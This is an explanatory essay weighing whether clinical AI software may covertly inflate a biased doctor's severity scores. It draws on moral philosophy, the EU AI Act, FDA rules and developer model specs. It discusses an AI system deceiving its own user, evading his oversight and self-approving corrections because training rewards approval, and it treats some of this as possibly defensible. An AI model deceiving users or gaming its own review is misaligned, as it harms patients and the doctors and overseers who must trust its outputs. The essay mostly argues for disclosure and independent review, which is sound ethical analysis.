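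Someone has to read the log, and that reviewer should work for neither the developer nor the doctor's department. The reviewer should be able to open the log directly instead of waiting for the developer to report a problem. If independent clinicians reassess 30 randomly chosen corrections every three months, and one correction in ten is wrong, the chance that a sample includes at least one wrong correction is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. The reviewer should also have the power to stop the correction and to refuse any increase in its size.

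Each correction should have an end date, after which it lapses unless the reviewer renews it on fresh evidence about that doctor. The developer should plan how to end the correction before it starts, since a sudden return to honest scores could leave even a patient with a score of 9 untreated. It would be safest to tell the doctor about the correction when it ends, so that he can stop discounting the scores at once.

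The hospital also has to tell any patients whom the correction has harmed, because they can't seek redress for harm they don't know about. They may need further treatment or damages. The doctor may have a claim too, if someone has blamed him for a decision he based on a false score, and the hospital should correct his record.

A hospital that disclosed each correction after it ended could keep the practice fully secret only until the end of the first one. Unlike participants in an experiment, who go home afterwards, doctors go on working together, so once the hospital has told the first doctor, his colleagues will soon hear about it. Any later correction would then operate under something close to general disclosure.

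## Whether a biased person may be deceived for someone else's sake

A hospital that adopted all the safeguards for covert correction would still be deceiving a doctor who had not consented to anything. If meeting the five criteria is enough to justify the deception, the doctor has no legitimate complaint, even though none of the criteria concerns what the developer owes him.

A biased doctor's complaint about being deceived depends on how he is biased. One doctor wants to treat every patient who scores 6 or above, but misreads one group's scores as 2 points lower than they are. Another reads every score correctly but deliberately requires an 8 from that group.

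### Where the criteria come from

The philosopher W. D. Ross called a duty "prima facie" if it binds us unless it conflicts with a stronger one. The University of Washington's *Principles of Bioethics* explains that what a person ought to do in a given case depends on weighing all the competing duties. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress use this idea in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Because weighing can easily become an excuse for doing what one already wanted, they list six conditions for overriding a prima facie duty. The table compares these conditions with the two published lists of criteria.

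| Beauchamp and Childress | 2023 list | 2024 list |
|---|---|---|
| There are better reasons to follow the overriding duty than the infringed one | Not listed | G must far outweigh H |
| The objective has a realistic prospect of achievement | Listed | Listed |
| No morally preferable alternative exists | Not listed | Not listed |
| The infringement is the least that will achieve the goal | Least deception | Least compensation |
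| The agent minimises the bad effects of the infringement | Listed, for the AI system | Listed, for the AI system |
| The agent treats all affected parties impartially | Not listed | Not listed |

The 2023 list follows the textbook almost word for word in places. One of its conditions even refers to "the moral objective justifying the infringement", though the rest of the list is about deception. Swaminathan and Danks cite a review of the textbook for the claim that honesty can be overridden, but they give no source for the list itself. The conditions they added are evidence of harm and belief in the affected person's consent.

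The last-resort condition outside the numbered list is weaker than the textbook's requirement to look for alternatives. Swaminathan and Danks rule out deception if there is another way to reach the goal. Beauchamp and Childress rule it out if there is a morally preferable alternative, even one that might achieve slightly less. For example, it could be preferable to put a note on the screen and get a second opinion on patients the doctor still wants to send home than to show a false score, even if this missed a few of those patients.

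The first condition has also changed. Beauchamp and Childress compare the duty that prevails with the duty it overrides, which here is honesty towards the doctor, but the 2024 list leaves honesty out of the comparison.

None of the five criteria requires impartiality. Suppose a hospital earns money from every operation. One of its surgeons operates too rarely on patients from a certain group, while another operates on people who don't need it. The hospital has the system covertly correct the first surgeon and ignore the second. This correction can meet all five criteria, because they apply to one correction at a time. But the hospital is choosing whom to deceive and which patients to protect based on what earns it money. It should protect both groups of patients, preferably by honest means.

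An impartial developer would also give proper weight to the doctor's interests. Swaminathan and Danks accept that no principle of biomedical ethics takes absolute precedence, but they claim that beneficence, the duty to benefit others, "overtakes" when a user's biases could be expected to lead to "suboptimal or biased outcomes". Almost any decision could be better in some way, so this claim comes close to giving beneficence absolute precedence.

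### Defending the patient

A developer could argue that deceiving the doctor is a way of defending his patient. Most people think that a bystander may use reasonable force to stop an attack, although the attacker hasn't agreed to it. Deceit often does less damage than force, so it should sometimes be permissible too. The argument would go like this:

1. The doctor is about to wrong a patient by denying her treatment she needs.
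2. A false score will prevent this.
3. Nothing less objectionable will prevent it.
4. The harm done by the deception is small compared with the harm it prevents.
5. Someone who is about to wrong another person has no claim against deception that is necessary and proportionate to prevent it.
6. So the developer may deceive the doctor.

The criteria help with most of these premises. The patient's consent matters too, because a victim can refuse to be defended. But the criteria do not support the fifth premise, which is the only one about what the developer owes the doctor.

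The first premise requires evidence about the particular doctor. A system that shows every doctor a 9 also deceives the unbiased ones, and the argument doesn't apply to them because they aren't about to wrong anyone. Airports also search every passenger to catch a few dangerous ones, but passengers know about the searches and can decide not to fly.

Immanuel Kant questioned the second premise in *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy* (1797). In his example, a murderer comes to your door and asks whether your friend, his intended victim, is inside. Kant argued that you may not lie even then. If you say that your friend is out, and he has slipped away unnoticed, the murderer may leave, meet him in the street and kill him. Kant would then hold you partly responsible for the death, but not if you had told the truth.

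The patient a clinic is already treating is in a similar position to the friend. If the system reports her 7 as a 9, and the doctor gives her a second course of treatment that injures her, the developer bears much of the responsibility. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, likewise warn that an AI agent may misjudge whether its lie helps, and that people may resent a lie more than an honest mistake.

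Kant's conclusion is still too strong. A developer who knows that a doctor will probably send a sick patient home can't avoid all responsibility by reporting the 7 accurately. A small chance that a lie will backfire is a reason for caution, but the honest answer is sometimes riskier.

Kant also assumed that the householder couldn't avoid answering yes or no. Software could instead recommend treatment outright, or require a second doctor's signature before anyone sends home a patient at 7. A developer may have months to arrange something better than deception, while the householder has only a few seconds to respond. This makes the third premise much harder to establish for the doctor than for the murderer.

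Deception can also seem necessary because an institution won't pay for the alternative. Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, describe carers who tell white lies, or seat residents in deep, low chairs so that they can't get up and wander off. They note that some of these practices may reflect a lack of resources, and that a well-staffed home could do without the chairs. Similarly, a false score may be the only way to protect a patient because the hospital hasn't hired enough doctors to give second opinions. The developer might then be justified in using the false score, but the hospital couldn't use the shortage to excuse the deception indefinitely.

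### Whether the doctor has lost his claim to the truth

Kant was replying to the French writer Benjamin Constant, who thought that we owe the truth only to people with a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others. This explains why the murderer has no right to know where his victim is, since he has no legitimate use for the information.

The doctor needs the score to look after the patient. Even a deliberately biased doctor uses it to choose a dose or decide whom to see first, and he is accountable for those decisions. He is therefore entitled to an accurate score partly for the patient's sake, and she could perhaps waive that part of his claim. But he also has his own interest in not being manipulated at work, which she can't waive for him.

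Christine Korsgaard defended lying to the murderer in *The Right to Lie* (1986), using Kant's own principle that people should act only in ways that would still work if everyone did the same. Lies usually fail this test because people stop believing statements they expect to be false. But a murderer normally hides his purpose and assumes the householder hasn't guessed it, so he would believe the lie even if everyone lied to murderers.

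Kant's principle of treating people as ends, and never merely as means, still forbids the lie, because people can't agree to a deception they don't know about. Korsgaard regards the principle as an ideal that we may set aside when following it would make us tools of evil.

Her first test makes it easier to justify deceiving the misreading doctor than the deliberate one, which is odd because the misreading doctor is less blameworthy. He thinks he is unbiased, so even if he knew that systems corrected biased doctors, he would assume that his own scores were accurate, and the correction would keep working. The deliberate doctor would have reason to suspect his scores, unless he thought that nobody had noticed what he was doing.

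Korsgaard sets the ideal aside because the murderer tries to use the householder's honesty to commit a crime. But that reason doesn't apply to the misreading doctor, who isn't trying to use anyone's honesty for a bad purpose. Showing him a true 7 doesn't make the developer his accomplice.

Seana Shiffrin's *Speech Matters* (2014) defines a lie as a statement that the speaker doesn't believe but presents as something the listener may take to be the speaker's belief. On her account, lying is wrong because it damages the main way people learn what others think, even if nobody ends up with a false belief. The false 9 is therefore a lie to both doctors, including the one who reads it as a 7.

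Shiffrin allows a false answer to the murderer because his purpose suspends the usual presumption that people will speak to him truthfully. But the suspension covers only information that would help him commit the crime, and the reason for it must be accessible to him. The deliberate doctor could understand why someone might withhold an accurate score from him, but the misreading doctor couldn't, because he doesn't know he is misreading anything.

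Philosophers of self-defence disagree about whether a person must be at fault to lose protection against harm. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Self-Defense* (1991) that we may use force even against someone who threatens us through no fault of his own. Jeff McMahan thinks the person must bear some moral responsibility for the threat, but need not be to blame for it. In one of his examples, a careful driver's well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. McMahan considers the driver liable to defensive force because he chose to drive, knowing that cars carry this risk.

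A misreading doctor resembles the driver. He chose to practise medicine and could have known that doctors are sometimes biased, so he may have lost some protection against being deceived. But defensive harm must also be necessary. Nobody may shoot the driver if shouting a warning would make him steer away, and the doctor, who wants to treat these patients properly, may well respond to a warning. He therefore keeps his claim to a warning and has, at most, lost his claim to an accurate score when a warning would fail.

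Swaminathan and Danks observe that restrictions on the autonomy of convicted criminals are often justified, which suggests another comparison. But a convict knows the charge and has had a chance to answer the evidence in court. The doctor does not know the charge and has had no chance to answer it, and his answer might have shown that he was right about the patient.

If the doctor keeps his claim to honesty but the patient's need outweighs it, deceiving him may still be permissible, but only for a substantial benefit, and the developer owes him something afterwards. Ross thought that someone who breaks a promise in order to help a person in distress should make it up to the person he let down. Similarly, the developer would owe the doctor at least an explanation. If the doctor had lost his claim altogether, a smaller benefit might be enough, and the developer would owe him nothing.

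The earthquake survey by Chakraborti and Kambhampati suggests that people do consider the burden on the person misled. Some participants imagined blocking a teammate's route through a damaged building to make him take a longer way round and open a door they needed. They were ambivalent about doing this to a human, but about 60 per cent approved when the teammate was a robot.

### Tests based on trust

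Other accounts of permissible deception begin with the person deceived. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* (Kim et al., 2021) argues that a lie is unethical if it betrays trust the speaker has invited. Its main example is a used-car sale. The dealer overstates the lowest price he would accept, and the buyer understates her budget. Neither does wrong, because neither expects the other to be truthful about this. But if the dealer falsely says that mechanics have recently certified the airbags, he betrays her trust, because buyers normally rely on what dealers say about safety.

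A severity score is like the statement about the airbags, because a hospital that gives its doctors a clinical tool invites them to rely on it. The false score of 9 therefore wrongs both doctors.

Kim and colleagues also give an economic model of how much a system would lie. A buyer gives weight α, between 0 and 1, to the system's statements as opposed to other evidence. One more unit of exaggeration raises her estimate by α, so the system exaggerates until another unit would cost it α, for instance through damage to the company's reputation. If exaggerating by ℓ units costs ℓ²/8, the next unit costs about ℓ/4, so the system exaggerates by 4α units. That is 4 units if she relies wholly on the system and 2 units if she gives its statements half the weight. Buyers who know how much exaggeration to expect allow for it and aren't misled.

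Bluffing about a price is harmless because the other side expects it and allows for it. If the doctor allowed for a covert correction in the same way, the correction would have no effect. The misreading doctor does take 2 points off the score, but only because he misjudges these patients, and he still trusts the system.

The invitation to trust depends partly on local expectations. Kim and colleagues think a system may bluff about prices in the United States but not in a Scandinavian country, where people expect more openness. A hospital could change what its doctors expect by telling them the system adjusts some scores.

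The test is too strict to be a complete account of wrongful lying. A householder who tells the murderer that his friend is out also invites trust and betrays it, yet most people would approve of the lie. Kim and colleagues accept that there may be counterexamples. Their account is more useful for explaining what the developer does to the doctor than for deciding whether a patient's need could justify it.

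*Truthful AI* (2021) describes a standard under which the doctor's expectations don't matter. A truthful AI system avoids stating falsehoods, and an honest one avoids asserting anything it doesn't believe. A system that reports a 9 when it knows the patient is at 7 is neither truthful nor honest. It is less clear whether the system is lying, because the paper defines a lie as a false statement optimised for the speaker's benefit. The 9 might not be a lie if the system reports it under a rule that a developer wrote for the patients' sake, but it arguably would be if the system learned to report it because doing so earned more reward.

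### Tests based on the deceived person's own aims

A deception might be easier to justify if it helps the deceived person achieve what he wants. *Ravines and Sugar Pills* defends this view for doctors who prescribe placebos without saying so. The doctor must intend to promote the patient's ends, not her own. She must also have good reason to believe that the patient would rather get better than have true beliefs about his treatment, and that the placebo is necessary. If another treatment is available, deceiving him takes away his choice between options that may reflect different values.

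Deceiving the misreading doctor might pass a version of this test. He wants to treat everyone at 6 or above, and he may care more about that than about seeing the system's true estimate. The correction must still be necessary, and it isn't if he would listen to a warning. Deceiving the deliberate doctor fails the test at the start, because the false score defeats his purpose.

Christian Tarsney draws a similar distinction in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024). On his account, an AI system's statement is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, which include being well informed and having time to think. It is manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions.

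If a doctor who misreads scores were well informed, he would believe that the patient was at 7 and would treat her. The false 9 leads him to the same belief and choice, so it is neither deceptive about her condition nor manipulative. It does mislead him about the system's estimate, which matters if he later relies on the figure. A deliberate doctor who sees the 9 believes that the patient is sicker than she is, and he treats her when he would otherwise have sent her home. For him, the 9 is both deceptive and manipulative, unless better information would also have changed his values.

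Tarsney's account describes the misreading doctor's situation well, but it could excuse too much. A developer who is confident about what people would believe after careful thought could use it to justify telling them all sorts of falsehoods that lead them to those beliefs. Tarsney wants AI systems held to stricter standards than people, and he recommends extensive transparency about the content they generate.

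In 2007, Daniel Sokol published a checklist in the *BMJ* for doctors considering deceiving a patient, though he thought such deception was very rarely acceptable. Swaminathan and Danks cite his article when they argue that the patient's presumed consent makes the correction permissible. But in Sokol's cases, the patient is the person deceived. If the developer deceives the doctor, the corresponding consent is the doctor's. A doctor who misreads might give it, but one who acts deliberately almost certainly wouldn't.

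*Robot lies in health care* (Matthias, 2015) raises the same difficulty. It concerns users who misunderstand what a robot can do. In Cox and colleagues' summary of its conditions, a robot's lies should serve the patient's best interests, increase the patient's autonomy, cause no harm and be transparent. If the doctor takes the patient's place as the deceived user, the correction reduces his control over his decision. The real patient, however, may gain an option that the doctor would have denied her. Whichever of them we consider, a secret correction fails the transparency condition for both doctors.

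Tom Sorell and Heather Draper are more permissive. According to Sharkey and Sharkey's *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2020), Sorell and Draper hold that deception in robotics is wrong only when the deceiver manipulates someone for his own interests. On this view, a developer who wants only to help patients would be allowed to deceive either doctor, but the hospital that corrects only the surgeon who costs it money would not.

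Sharkey and Sharkey reject this focus on motives and judge deception by its likely effects on individuals and society. They also think deception can occur without anyone intending it, so a correction that a system learns by itself would count as deception. On their view, either doctor's correction could be acceptable if the benefit to patients exceeded the damage to records, training and trust. This is a sensible way to assess harm, but someone can have reason to object to being deceived even if the results are good.

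### When the developer cannot tell which doctor he has

A developer who doesn't know how the doctor is biased could try to combine these arguments. If the doctor is misreading scores, the correction helps him do what he wants. If he is deliberately holding one group to a higher standard, he is knowingly wronging patients and has lost his claim to an accurate score. He has no grounds for complaint in either case, so the developer doesn't need to find out which is true.

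But the doctor may instead be acting on information that the system lacks, in which case the correction interferes with a good decision. The misreading doctor can also object that the developer should have told him about his mistake, since they both wanted the same result.

The case for deceiving the doctor is therefore strongest when his bias is deliberate. But a hospital that can prove he is knowingly denying people treatment also has enough evidence to take those decisions away from him. It would be strange to leave him in charge of these patients and manage him with false scores.

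Covert correction might be defensible for a short time while the hospital investigates. Suppose the hospital has good evidence against him but needs another two weeks to complete its case, a warning would let him hide what he was doing, and no colleague is free to review his decisions. Patients with scores of 6 and 7 will keep arriving during those two weeks. A false score could protect them until the hospital is ready to confront him.

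## Whether the policy could be made public, and what present rules allow

A hospital that shows a doctor false scores for two weeks while it investigates him can't tell him so at the time. But it could announce beforehand that it sometimes does this to doctors under investigation, just as police can say that they carry out surprise searches without saying where the next one will be. If the hospital would refuse to announce even that, its doctors have good reason to suspect that the policy treats them unfairly.

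### The publicity condition

The *publicity condition* requires that a policy could be openly defended to those subject to it. John Rawls applies such a condition to principles of justice in a passage of *A Theory of Justice* (1971) quoted in Eggleston's *Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (2013). The people choosing the principles assume that everyone will know as much about them as if everyone had agreed to them. Everyone must both follow a principle and know that the others accept it. Rawls was writing about principles for a whole society, but doctors also can't accept or reject a hospital's rule if they don't know it exists.

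Kant had proposed a similar test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), he held that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if the rule behind them "is incompatible with publicity". Passing the test doesn't make a policy right. A ruler too powerful for anyone to stop can announce that he will execute rebels, and a hospital could announce an unfair policy to doctors who can't afford to resign.

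Sissela Bok turned the publicity test into a procedure in *Lying* (1978). According to Fullinwider's *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, someone tempted to lie first looks for truthful alternatives, considers how the lie would affect the people involved and general trust, and asks how other reasonable people would see his reasons. He should then try those reasons on a real audience, including "persons of all allegiances", because people planning a lie find good reasons for it too easily, and people who have been lied to hardly ever find any.

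For the biased doctor, that audience would have to include doctors, patients from every group, and the nurses who read the files. A developer who consults only his colleagues and the patients he hopes to help leaves out the people most likely to object. He could also imagine himself in the doctor's position. Suppose his managers think programmers underrate the faults they find, so they have the company's software secretly inflate the severity of every fault he looks at. He might accept this if they had told him beforehand that it could happen, but he would probably be angry if they hadn't and he found out.

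Henry Sidgwick defended the opposite view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). As a utilitarian, he judged actions by how much happiness they produce, and he thought that secrecy could make an action right that would be wrong if done openly. A rare helpful lie may do little damage if nobody hears about it, but if people openly accepted such lies, their aversion to lying would fade and lies would spread. Sidgwick contrasted lying with celibacy, which a society can openly permit because most people will still want to marry. He added that his opinion about secrecy "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

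Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They argue that anyone who judges actions by their consequences has to accept that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. Brad Hooker replied in *Publicity in morality* (2010), defending the idea that moral rules must be suitable for teaching and for justifying one's behaviour to others. Eggleston rejects the publicity condition as question-begging and too demanding, because a moral theory might be correct even if people would be happier believing a different one.

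Even if Eggleston is right about moral theories, that may not help the developer much. A hospital's policy is an arrangement between people who have to work together, unlike a theory, which may be true whether or not anyone believes it. Those people have a claim to know the policy's terms, whichever moral theory is correct.

Sidgwick's argument also supports the developer less than it seems to, because the benefits of a covert policy depend on its staying secret. Suppose 500 hospitals use the same software, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance a year of exposing a hidden correction. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one exposure within a year is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92 per cent. A company that sells the software to hundreds of hospitals therefore has much less reason to expect secrecy than a doctor who privately deceives one colleague.

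### A secret adjustment under a public policy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a police force can't publish the date of a raid on the local mafia, because the suspects would hide. This doesn't make the raid unjust. Kant's test applies to the rule behind an action, so police can keep the date secret as long as they could defend the rule openly. Similarly, telling the doctor that a 9 is really a 7 would defeat the correction, but the hospital could still announce that it makes such corrections.

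A general announcement reveals less than a specific one. Nobody would object to a rule that the hospital "may use any lawful means to benefit patients", but the doctors would learn nothing from it. The encyclopedia treats this as an unsolved problem for Kant's test, because almost any policy will pass if it is described vaguely enough.

An announcement of covert correction should at least let doctors know what might happen to them and object to it. The hospital would have to say that the system may misreport severity scores to offset the expected bias of the doctor reading them, and by how many points. It should also name someone doctors can complain to. A statement that the software "presents information in ways that support good decisions" would not be enough.

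The hospital would also need an answer for a doctor who asks whether a particular score has been altered. American agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response, and the system could respond the same way. But if it confirmed unaltered scores and refused to comment only on altered ones, each refusal would reveal a correction. It would therefore have to refuse every time, even when the doctor needed an exact score to choose a dose and the one on the screen was correct.

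### What doctors would do if they knew

Swaminathan and Danks compare their proposal to social compensation, in which a member of a team does extra work because he expects another member to fall short. But a nurse can tell a careless colleague that she is double-checking his charts, and her checks will work just as well. False scores work only if the person using them doesn't know which ones are false, so the hospital has to consider what he would do if he knew that some were false.

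Suppose the hospital announces that the system adds 2 points to one group's scores whenever the doctor has a record of undertreating that group, and that this applies to one doctor in ten. The doctor who misreads the group thinks he is unbiased and puts the chance that his scores are raised at 10 per cent. He therefore takes off 0.2 points, the average increase he expects. When a patient at 7 appears as a 9, he misreads it as a 7, takes off 0.2 and still treats her. A patient at 6 ends up at 5.8, so he would send her home if he acted on differences that small.

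The doctor who deliberately requires an 8 from the group knows his own habits. If he is 80 per cent sure that the system raises his scores, he takes 1.6 points off the 9, gets 7.4 and sends the patient home. If he knew that the correction had been raised to 3 points, the most that the scale allows for a patient at 7, he would take off 2.4 and get 7.6, still below the 8 he requires.

General disclosure would therefore mostly preserve the correction for doctors who might well have listened to an open warning, but stop it from working for doctors who would have ignored one. Doctors may also learn to work around the system. Swaminathan and Danks note that people familiar with recommendation software often change their behaviour to get the results they want.

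The policy's failure with the deliberate doctor doesn't show that it is unjust. David Luban suggests, and the encyclopedia agrees, that such a failure counts against a policy only if people defeat it at least partly for morally justifiable reasons. The deliberate doctor has no such reason, because he discounts his scores to go on denying people treatment. But an unbiased doctor may discount his scores because he wants to know how ill his patients are. If he took off the same 0.2 points, he could send home a patient with an unaltered score of 6. His reason is good, so the harm to his patients does count against the policy.

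A hospital could avoid some of this by restricting corrections to doctors under formal investigation and announcing that policy. The other doctors could then trust their scores, at least if the hospital told them they weren't under investigation. But it couldn't keep doing that for long, because a doctor who didn't get this assurance would realize they were under investigation.

### The system as its own judge

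Swaminathan's thesis includes a check that resembles Bok's. The system should "self-analyze" to establish that the last two criteria hold, checking whether it could justify what it showed the doctor to a court, a professional body or another group of reasonable people. Swaminathan hopes this will make the system reconsider the strengths and weaknesses of its justifications. The later paper with Danks omits this step.

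The proposal keeps the first part of Bok's procedure, in which the person planning the lie examines his own reasons, and drops the second, in which he presents them to other people. Bok added the second part because self-examination is unreliable. A real court would also hear from the doctor, who might explain that the patient was already getting treatment elsewhere, but the system has only its own evidence when it imagines the hearing.

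Suppose the system proposes 100 corrections, and 20 are mistakes because a clinic is already treating those patients. The record doesn't mention the clinic, so the system approves all 100, and more careful reasoning wouldn't reveal the mistakes. A reviewer who contacted the patients might catch 15 of the mistakes and wrongly stop 4 of the good corrections. That would leave 76 good corrections and 5 mistakes.

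The system may also gain from approving its own corrections. In Swaminathan's model of the doctor, interfering increases the average reward whenever it works more than a third of the time, so a system trained on those rewards will learn to approve many corrections that are probably wrong.

The patient's interests can require a much higher success rate. In the earlier example, where the patient gains 4 units from a correct intervention and loses 6 from a mistaken one, the threshold was 60 per cent. If a correction has a 50 per cent chance of being right, then on average the system gains half a point by approving it and the patient loses 1 unit. This can happen without the system lying about its reasons, because training has favoured whatever assessments lead to approval.

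The developer could penalise the system when an outside panel rejects one of its corrections. If the panel checks one in 20 corrections and would reject every one of this kind, the penalty must exceed 10 points to outweigh the system's average gain of half a point. But a system that learns from the panel's verdicts may also learn which arguments persuade the panel, some of which will be unsound.

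Self-review is more useful for stopping corrections than for approving them. A system that concludes it couldn't defend a correction gives up a possible reward, so its refusal is more credible than its approval. Approval should come from someone who gains nothing by it. A judge also issues a search warrant without hearing from the suspect, but she has no stake in the search, and the suspect can challenge it afterwards.

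### European Union law

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and regulates others that it classes as high-risk. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else.

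The false 9 plausibly meets all of these conditions except the one about harm. If it gets a sick patient the treatment she needs, it does her no significant harm, so Article 5 probably doesn't forbid it. The answer is less clear for a system that shows every doctor a 9. In the earlier hospital example, such a system changed 37 decisions and made 10 of them worse. If those 10 patients risked serious side effects, a regulator could argue that significant harm was reasonably likely. Article 5 has no stated provision for offsetting that harm with benefits to the other 27. The European Commission's guidelines on the article (2025) call for a case-by-case assessment of factors including the harm's severity and reversibility.

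According to the Act's preamble, the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy or physical rehabilitation, that follows medical standards, including those on explicit consent. This could protect some of the helpful deceptions that Swaminathan and Danks cite, such as a rehabilitation robot that distorts what patients see of their own movements. That case differs from showing false scores to a doctor who never agreed to them, because the patient who is deceived has also consented.

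The rules for high-risk systems would make secrecy harder, but most of them don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices.

Article 13 will then require the provider (usually the developer) to give the deployer (here the hospital) the information it needs to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. A developer who concealed the adjustments from the hospital would break this rule. But the article covers what the hospital is told, so on its own it might allow the developer and the hospital to conceal the adjustments from the doctor.

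Article 14 makes that difficult. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or override it. A doctor who takes a false 9 for the system's estimate isn't interpreting it correctly, and although he can override the 9, he doesn't know there is an adjustment to override. If he is the person responsible for oversight, a covert correction is very hard to reconcile with the article. The hospital could appoint someone else who sees the true scores. That might satisfy the wording, but it would be odd to call the oversight effective when the person making the decision has no part in it.

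Article 14 also shows that the EU prefers to deal with biased users by making them aware of their bias, which is the opposite of correcting it covertly. Overseers must be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names and, to their knowledge, the first that any EU law has named. Covertly correcting the deliberate doctor even depends on automation bias, since it works only if he trusts the number on the screen.

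Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that awareness is enough, because the design of a system and the conditions in which people use it also cause automation bias. They add that the bias will be hard to prove in a particular case, since often nobody knows what the unbiased decision would have been. A developer trying to show that a doctor is biased faces the same difficulty. Their criticism supports better design and more research, but not false outputs.

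### United States rules

American law doesn't specifically prohibit covert correction in medical software, but secrecy can subject the software to regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that supports doctors' decisions is exempt because it doesn't count as a medical device. One condition is that a doctor can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations and so doesn't have to rely primarily on them. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, explains how developers can meet this condition, for instance by describing the software's data and logic in plain language.

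A system that covertly raises scores would fail this condition. Part of the basis for the 9 is the doctor's own record of undertreating patients, which he can't review if nobody tells him about it. Failing the condition doesn't make the software illegal, but the FDA may then regulate it as a device, and the developer may have to show that it is safe and effective. The developer could hardly do this without telling the FDA about the adjustments. Federal law also prohibits selling devices with false or misleading labelling, and the developer would risk breaking that law by describing the displayed score as the system's actual estimate.

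The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the general ban on deceptive business practices, could act against a developer who sold a hospital scores described as accurate and altered them without telling the hospital. The case would be weaker if the hospital knew, because the customer would no longer be the one deceived.

Recent federal policy on altered outputs is aimed at state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. It directed the FTC to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter their "truthful outputs". The order criticised a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination on the ground that it might force models to produce false results. These instructions don't forbid developers to alter scores on their own initiative. But if changing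 a truthful output to satisfy a state law can deceive the public, changing one to offset a doctor's bias presumably can too.

### The rules AI developers set for their own models

Some developers hold themselves to stricter rules than the law requires. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, rules out even white lies, as well as false impressions created through technically true statements or selective emphasis. Reordering a page to alarm the doctor would therefore be no better than a false 9. A business that builds a product on Claude can limit what Claude talks about, but can't instruct it to deceive users in these ways.

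The constitution also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test applies to each act of influence, so it is stricter than asking only whether the general policy could be made public. A hospital might be willing to announce that it adjusts some scores, but the system still couldn't tell a doctor that it had adjusted the score he was looking at.

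OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave, also prohibits models from misleading users by making false statements or deliberately leaving out important information. In the versions from late 2025, explicit instructions can override this default, subject to the document's other rules. Without such instructions, a model must not covertly pursue goals that materially affect what it tells people unless the business using the model, the user or both, as appropriate, have been told and have consented. A separate rule forbids a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda.

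The two documents could therefore lead to different results if a hospital ordered the correction. Anthropic's rules would still forbid it. OpenAI's rules leave more room for argument, because the hospital has given an explicit instruction and the goal is the hospital's, not the model's. The answer under OpenAI's rules would depend largely on whether the doctor also had to consent. A system that learned to raise scores without being told to would break both sets of rules.

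Anthropic's main reasons are that people will rely more on what AI systems tell them as the systems become more capable, and that a model talks to so many people that a lie which seems justified in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. Suppose a model has 10 million conversations a day and lies only when it judges that a lie will prevent serious harm. If that happens once in 100,000 conversations, the model tells 100 lies a day, and if it misjudges one case in ten, 10 of those lies are mistakes. Users in the other 9,999,900 conversations have no way of knowing that they weren't lied to.

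A rule against all lies will sometimes give a prejudiced doctor accurate information at his patient's expense, which is the argument for allowing exceptions. Most people would lie to the murderer in Kant's example, who asks where his intended victim is, and would think less of someone who refused. Anthropic's constitution doesn't include lying among its absolute prohibitions, though it comes close. But a person who lies in an emergency makes one decision, usually knows the people involved, and can answer for it afterwards. A developer who builds the exception into a model has to rely on the model to recognise emergencies among millions of conversations, often from a few lines of text.

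The exception is also less necessary for software than for the householder at the door. Software that may not show a false 9 can still display the 7, with a plain statement that the patient needs treatment and a request that the doctor record his reasons if he disagrees. If he is likely to ignore all this, the hospital can have the system alert a second doctor and tell everyone about the arrangement.
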